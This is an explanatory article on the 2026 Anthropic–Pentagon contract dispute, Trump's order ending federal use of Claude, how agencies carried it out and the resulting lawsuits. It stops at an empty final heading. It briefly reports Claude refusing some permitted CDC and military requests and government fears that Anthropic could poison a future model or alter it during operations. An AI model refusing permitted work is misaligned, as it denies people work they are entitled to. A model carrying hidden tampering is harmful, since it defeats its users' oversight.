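# Trump's 2026 order to stop federal use of Anthropic's Claude

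## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. The order followed months of failed contract talks between the company and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic challenged the government's response in two lawsuits, and the courts reached opposite rulings.

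### Claude in government before the dispute

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company released its first Claude model in March 2023. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from very large datasets and generates text in reply to a user's instructions, or "prompts". With access to software tools, it can also carry out longer tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.

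The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It got the model largely through other companies. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) describes two routes into classified systems: Amazon's Top Secret Cloud, and the Artificial Intelligence Platform of Palantir, a software firm with extensive Pentagon contracts. Since March 2025, these platforms have carried Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its San Francisco lawsuit, Claude Gov handles classified information and cybersecurity data better than the commercial models do and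 refuses fewer requests, such as those for threat analysis or help with a military operation.

Every Anthropic customer accepts a usage policy, the contract terms that list prohibited uses of Claude. The standard policy bans designing weapons and watching people without their consent, among many other things. The Pentagon's partners agreed to a shorter policy. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always contained the two restrictions.

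The fullest account of how those restrictions worked is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided the San Francisco case in August 2026. In it, Judge Rita Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores or see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might well never have found out if the military had broken the terms. It also cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

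A model may still decline a request because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals while using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said the Pentagon was impatient partly because Claude might unexpectedly block some military application.

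For a long time the two restrictions did not trouble the Pentagon's security reviewers. While they were in force, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, cleared Claude for cloud systems at the highest security levels below classified. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to identify uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements. In August the General Services Administration announced another deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

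Anthropic's relations with the White House were already worse than this record suggests. Albergotti recounted that the company had lobbied in 2025 against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. That September, it also turned down contractors who wanted to use its models for federal law enforcement work, including surveillance of US citizens.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

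The failed contract talks began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic was discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving commercial AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Later that year, by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon extended the demand to every present and future deployment of Claude, including those for government customers already working under the company's terms.

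Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Silicon Valley executive, negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

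An exchange in early December did lasting damage, and the two sides disagree about what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them, would Anthropic refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account, in which Amodei's reply amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every draft it had proposed allowed Claude to support missile defense.

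Michael later said in a sworn declaration that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, presumably the same occasion, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The difference between the accounts matters in practice because a standing exception in a contract requires no phone call. AIChief reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied in her own declaration that anyone at the company had asked for a role in approving operations. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to limit operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

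On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's bargaining position general policy. In a memorandum to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026), he set out a strategy for an "AI-first" military and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment being the work of making a model reliably follow human intentions). He said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum does not mention Anthropic, but it left Michael with less room to bargain, because a concession to the company would now have been an exception to the Secretary's written instructions.

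Three days later Hegseth announced in a speech that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil and said the Pentagon would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". According to Albergotti's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026), a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking confirmed that he meant Anthropic. By the end of January the substance of the dispute was also public, with eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026) describing a fight over autonomous targeting and domestic surveillance.

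Michael and Amodei meanwhile argued by email from 4 December to 4 March. Their correspondence became public through the San Francisco case at the end of June, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes from it. In January, after some weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". Amodei restated the two restrictions. On 15 January he sent a long explanation of the company's proposed guardrails. He presented them as a matter of how the models behave and where they fail, and said he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any line between defensive and offensive weapons, though an exception for missile defense would seem to need one. Amodei objected that a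 promise to stay within the law would not exclude domestic surveillance, because US law permits some of it. He wrote that one late Pentagon draft appeared to "completely remove our redlines".

The emails also contain Amodei's repeated offer to have Anthropic help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the Pentagon decided the company was the wrong supplier.

### The Venezuela operation

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) repeated the claim but could not verify it. Two sources gave the same account in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), and said that the military had used Claude during the active operation,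 not just in preparation for it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done. Albergotti reported that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, but thought that it had played no meaningful role in the capture.

The quarrel was about a conversation after the raid. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". According to Albergotti, the subject came up at a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive, alarmed that Anthropic might resist such uses, reported the exchange to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael repeated the allegation publicly in March. Anthropic denied it throughout and said it had not discussed Claude's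 use in specific operations with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

A regular check-in would count as a routine discussion, so both sides may have been describing the same conversation and disagreeing only about its tone. The evidence in the San Francisco case did not settle the point. In his declaration there, Michael attributed the remark to an unnamed executive and did not identify the operation. Nothing in the government's record shows whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the morality of the mission or something else. Michael cited no step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use. The District Court also treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the President's order, that the company had no objection.

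The raid does not seem to have involved either of the two restrictions. Michael wrote in a 2 March memorandum that the existing contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly permitted the use that Anthropic had questioned. Officials already feared that a supplier might object in the middle of a mission, and the episode gave them a concrete case.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

After the reports about Venezuela, the Pentagon began to threaten Anthropic publicly. On 15 February Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering a complete break with the company. Axios's source, an official, argued that Anthropic's two restrictions left a large gray area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate use by use. The department was asking OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same "all lawful purposes" standard, and the official claimed that one had agreed and the other two were more flexible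 than Anthropic. Talks continued, and late that Sunday evening Amodei wrote to Michael with "a few points of clarification" after a meeting (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*). A week later the two sides were still deadlocked, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026).

Hegseth met with Amodei and Heck at the Pentagon on Tuesday 24 February. He brought his deputy, his chief spokesman, the under secretary for acquisition, the department's top lawyer and Michael, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A senior defense official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial. Hegseth raised the Palantir story, and Amodei denied it. Amodei also repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

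According to Heck's sworn account of the meeting, which went unchallenged in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever have a veto over it. He did not say the models were unsafe or open to sabotage. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" (the company's complaint and some press reports put the deadline at 5:01).

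Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security systems, and with a ban on working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used the law during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of ventilators and vaccines. A senior official told Axios that the aim in this case was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

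Heck and Axios both described the two threats as alternatives, but a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that Hegseth would do both. The two are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it. One official told Axios before the meeting that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Claude was then the only model in use on the military's classified systems. xAI had recently signed a contract to bring Grok onto them, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude.

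Before the deadline, the Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language, which Nolan (2026) called its "best and final" offer in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*. Amodei publicly rejected it on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said that the company's contracts with the department had never included the two disputed uses and that, as far as he knew, excluding them had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. He argued that the two threats contradicted each other and said they did not change the company's answer: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

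Amodei did not break off the talks. He said he preferred to keep serving the military with both restrictions in place, and he promised a smooth handover to another provider if the Pentagon dropped Claude. Michael responded by calling him a liar with a "God complex" who was willing to risk the nation's safety.

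## The order of 27 February and how agencies carried it out

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the Pentagon's deadline ran out, President Trump wrote on his social media platform, Truth Social, that he was directing every federal agency "to IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He added that the government "will not do business with them again". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to make the Pentagon obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

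The post made an exception for "Agencies like the Department of War" that used Anthropic's products "at various levels", giving them six months to phase the products out. If Anthropic was not helpful during that time, Trump wrote, he would compel it with "the Full Power of the Presidency", and it would face serious civil and criminal penalties. He cited no law that the company might break. Amodei had already offered by email to help with a move to another supplier.

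The instruction to stop immediately is hard to reconcile with the six-month phase-out. Most likely, agencies that could switch Claude off had to do so at once, while those that had built it into working systems had until late August. But Trump did not list the agencies in the second group. Nextgov, in *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*, took the phase-out to cover civilian agencies too, while Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, described it as a concession to the Pentagon. Defense One had reported the day before the order that replacing Anthropic's tools might take the Pentagon several months or longer.

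Trump does not appear to have followed his Truth Social post with a signed executive order, the usual way for presidents to give agencies lasting instructions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 March that the White House was preparing an order to remove Anthropic's AI from federal operations, and CBS News heard that Trump might issue it that week. In its August ruling, however, the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the post itself as the presidential directive and mentioned no later executive order against the company. Agencies acted without waiting for an executive order. State Department staff, for example, wrote that they were canceling Anthropic's work "per POTUS" (on the President's word).

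Anthropic said in its first response that it had "not yet received direct communication" from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks. It otherwise restated the position Amodei had set out the day before. The company sued on 9 March.

### Three measures and whom they barred

Hegseth posted on X shortly after the deadline passed, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and said he was directing the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Nextgov noted that Hegseth did not explain why a supply chain risk could stay on classified networks for that long.

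The following week, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Hegseth used Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a defense procurement law, in a letter dated 3 March that Anthropic received on 4 March. The Pentagon also used Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in San Francisco and the Section 4713 designation in Washington.

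The President's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation differ a good deal in reach:

| Measure | Who had to comply | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| The President's order, 27 February | Federal agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military | All business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military |
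| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and companies supplying its national security systems | Anthropic's products and services in those systems |

Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from "covered systems", such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. It gives him no power over other agencies' purchases, and he cannot use it to make every defense contractor drop a supplier. The regulations also exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract.

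Suppose a company sells boots to the Army and uses Claude only for its own accounts. The President's order requires the Army to stop using Claude, but it does not apply to the boot maker, which is a private business and can keep its subscription.

Hegseth's post applies to the company because it does business with the military and paying for Claude is commercial activity with Anthropic. The company must therefore give up either Claude or its Army contract. The six-month grace period does not apply to the company, since it covers only Anthropic's own services to the Pentagon.

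Under the Section 3252 designation, a company that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude for its bookkeeping can continue to do both, because its bookkeeping is not part of a national security system and its boots do not contain Claude. If the company later sold command software built on Claude to the Army, the designation would bar that software but not the use of Claude for bookkeeping.

According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, the government conceded in the San Francisco case that the designation applied only to covered systems, and that the Pentagon would not terminate contractors for using Claude in other work. It later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban in Hegseth's post. But at the March hearing the government's counsel had refused to agree to an injunction against the post, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it by late August. The District Court observed that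 the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly, by declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it, so contractors still had reason to be cautious.

### How agencies carried out the order

Several civilian agencies were using or testing Claude when the order came. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Department of Health and Human Services, where staff could query it securely, and the Office of Personnel Management, which was running a pilot.

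Many agencies acted within hours. On 27 February the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that it was removing Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts open to all agencies, and from USAi, its shared platform for AI models. Its alert to other agencies about USAi was the closest thing to a government-wide instruction. GSA also ended the 2025 deal that offered Claude to all three branches of government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was "terminating all use of Anthropic products". An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version of Claude, then asked employees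 on 2 March to identify what depended on it.

On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model and called its use "strictly prohibited". On 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was dropping all Anthropic products, and by the end of that week it had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March "until further guidance". The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and offices in the Department of Commerce removed the products in early March.

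Agencies responded differently. The District Court found that State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had ordered an end to the use of Claude. For Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the record showed steps toward compliance but no final decision. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of action by four other defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

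The Pentagon set the longest timetable. On 5 March its chief information officer told department leaders to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, which would have been 1 September. He also applied the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defense companies. These instructions went further than the Section 3252 designation, which covers only national security systems.

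### The "very close" email and the war with Iran

The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic while it prepared to exclude the company. Hegseth designated Anthropic on 3 March, based on a memorandum of 2 March in which Emil Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." He seems to have attached new wording of his own, and he wrote that he was running out of time. On 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had formally notified the company, which appeared to end the chance of further talks, Fortune (2026) reported.

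Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memorandum. She thought the evidence plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. The government's lawyers later described the danger as the possibility that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model, which no contract could prevent. If Michael believed that in March, it is difficult to see why he was pursuing a contract at all. He could have argued that a contract without the two restrictions would remove the danger, but that would conflict with the lawyers' later account.

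US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products. Within hours of the order, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), but signing the deal did not put a working replacement into the military's software.

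### Restored access and the Mythos model

On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation while the case went on. She delayed its effect for seven days, until 2 April. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists 17 agencies covered by the injunction, including the Pentagon. The injunction returned them to their position on the morning of 27 February, free to keep Claude or to drop it by ordinary lawful means, and expressly allowed the Pentagon to keep moving to other suppliers.

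The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The Pentagon sent its senior leaders a memorandum about the injunction on 2 April, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). The next day GSA withdrew its February announcement. It said it would continue to allow systems that connect to Anthropic's products and would offer the company's models in its chatbot, GSA Chat. In a status report of 6 April, which Mondaq summarized, the government told the court that it had rescinded earlier guidance against Anthropic and restored access to the company's products.

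Parts of the government soon wanted access to Anthropic's new model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. The District Court cited news reports from about the same time that the Office of Management and Budget was setting up procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was still treating the company as a supply chain risk under Section 4713.

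On 29 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new models, including Mythos. Seven weeks earlier, the White House had reportedly been drafting an order to remove Anthropic altogether. The Pentagon did not follow this change of direction. In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

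### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon missed both of its original target dates, 27 August under the President's order and 1 September under its own memorandum. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software, had moved "months ago". BBC News reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A week later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

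It is harder to establish how well the replacements work. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He and Sankar both had an interest in describing a smooth change, and neither offered measurements. One US official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official blamed this largely on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The comparison therefore shows little about how Claude performs against its replacements on classified work.

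Apart from the dispute, Michael also said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors.

### Effects on Anthropic's business

The largest loss figures are Anthropic's own forecasts. The company told the San Francisco court that if the restrictions stood in full, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It said its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These were estimates of what would happen without an injunction, and the injunction took effect less than five weeks after the President's order.

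The losses Anthropic documented were smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers, by the company's count, told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their relationships with the company. Trade associations for government contractors told the court of terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and confusion over products made with Claude's help. Even after the injunction, Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients to keep monitoring and auditing their use of Anthropic's products.

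The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. For the same reason, the growth does not show that Anthropic's forecast was wrong.

### What civilian agencies may use now

In August the District Court ruled that Anthropic was entitled to permanent protection against the President's order. Anthropic's constitutional claims succeeded even against the agencies that had taken only interim steps. In September, however, an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). As of early December 2026, civilian agencies could therefore use Claude despite the President's order, but did not have to. GSA gave notice of restored access in April, and individual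 agencies may since have chosen other products for reasons such as price or performance.

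## The two lawsuits and their opposite rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws, and challenges under those laws go to different courts. A supplier has 60 days to contest a Section 4713 exclusion by petitioning the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). No other court may review the exclusion. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal trial court in San Francisco, its home city. It also challenged the President's order and Hegseth's post in that suit. The Washington case concerns only the Section 4713 designation, not the President's order.

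The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the differences matter. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted Section 3252 in its August judgment. Section 4713 appears in the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | Section 4713 (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
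| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon can protect | National security systems | Information technology that the department or its contractors use |
| Notice to the supplier | The law requires notice to Congress, not to the supplier | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |

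Under both laws, the Secretary must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### Michael's memorandum and the evidence about access

The Pentagon's reasons came largely from Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and said the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

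Michael said the risk grew during the negotiations. He thought it manageable at first. It rose when Anthropic insisted on limits the law did not impose and, he said, on a role in approving operations. It rose again when the company took the dispute to the press and questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

Anthropic replied with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government did not contest their description of the technology. Anthropic cannot access a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not change on its own, and the company cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test on prompts that imitate real tasks before anyone may use it.

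The government's explanation then changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. In their final briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the fear was now that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

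That fear has some basis, because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a large language model. But the same fear applies to every supplier. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the only reason left for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin's injunction of 26 March was provisional. On 27 August she gave final judgment in a 59-page opinion. She ruled without a trial because she found no dispute over the facts that mattered. Anthropic won on most of its claims.

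Anthropic's main claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking. To win, Anthropic had to prove that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still avoid liability by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

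Lin rejected the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. Amodei had written a long essay in January about AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, discussed the subject in a New York Times interview in February, and then publicly explained his refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Lin considered the limits on government use of AI a matter of public concern, and the Supreme Court had held in a 2018 case about public sector unions that contract negotiations can raise such matters. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter speech.

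Lin inferred the officials' motive mainly from their own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been polite throughout. The measures also came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

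The government's lawyers argued that it would have acted anyway, because the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause without saying so publicly. Lin answered that the two restrictions had applied for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. She added that if Anthropic could poison a future model whatever its contract said, accepting the clause on 27 February would not have prevented the government's action.

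This is the most contestable step in Lin's judgment. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause. Amodei then refused the clause in public, so the refusal and the criticism came together. Press coverage had begun weeks earlier, which supports Lin's reading, but the evidence is also consistent with officials being angry about both. If they were, the legal test favors Anthropic, because the government must prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures.

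The government also invoked *Pickering* balancing, a test named after a 1968 Supreme Court case. The test gives the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors than over that of the general public. Lin held that it did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract by trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic even in private business. She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

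### Notice, procedure and the word "adversary"

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away a legal right. Damage to a reputation does not trigger that protection by itself, but it can when combined with the loss of a legal right. Lin found both, because the government had labeled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on *Hesai*, a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

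In an emergency, the government may act first and hear objections later, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money. Lin saw no emergency in this case, because the Pentagon itself decided when to install a new model. A hearing could also have changed the outcome, since Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

Lin ruled separately that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had argued that it did because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the law as aimed at hidden acts such as hacking, and the Senate report behind it discusses counterfeit parts and malicious code. Openly insisting on contract terms is quite different from such acts. She acknowledged that courts owe deference to the Pentagon's predictions about security risks, but found no basis for the designation "even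 according maximum deference".

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to discuss less intrusive measures when he notified Congress, but he sent six identical letters to congressional committees that discussed none, such as removing Claude through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. He said that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganization in 2025, but Lin replied that nobody had changed the regulation.

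The memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result on X. Lin concluded from this timing and the changing explanations that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

### The claim Anthropic lost and the relief it won

Anthropic also argued that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to drop one company. Lin rejected this argument. She found that Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing, and that under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She also found that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked any power of his own to give the order.

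Her ruling therefore rests on the order's motive and the lack of notice. It does not establish that a president may never tell agencies to avoid a supplier. A future order with a documented security reason, a fair hearing and no insults would be much harder to challenge on these grounds.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, cancellation of Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, and a permanent injunction. She left the detailed terms to a separate order. Trump was not a defendant, so the relief applies to the agencies that would carry out his instructions. The injunction was necessary because canceling the Pentagon's actions would not stop other agencies from carrying out the President's order again.

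The government asked Lin to keep the designation in force while giving the Pentagon a chance to correct it. She refused because the errors went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm from five months under her first injunction. She also denied its request for a seven-day delay. The judgment still lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The four defendants that took no part in the measures won on every claim.

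### The Washington ruling

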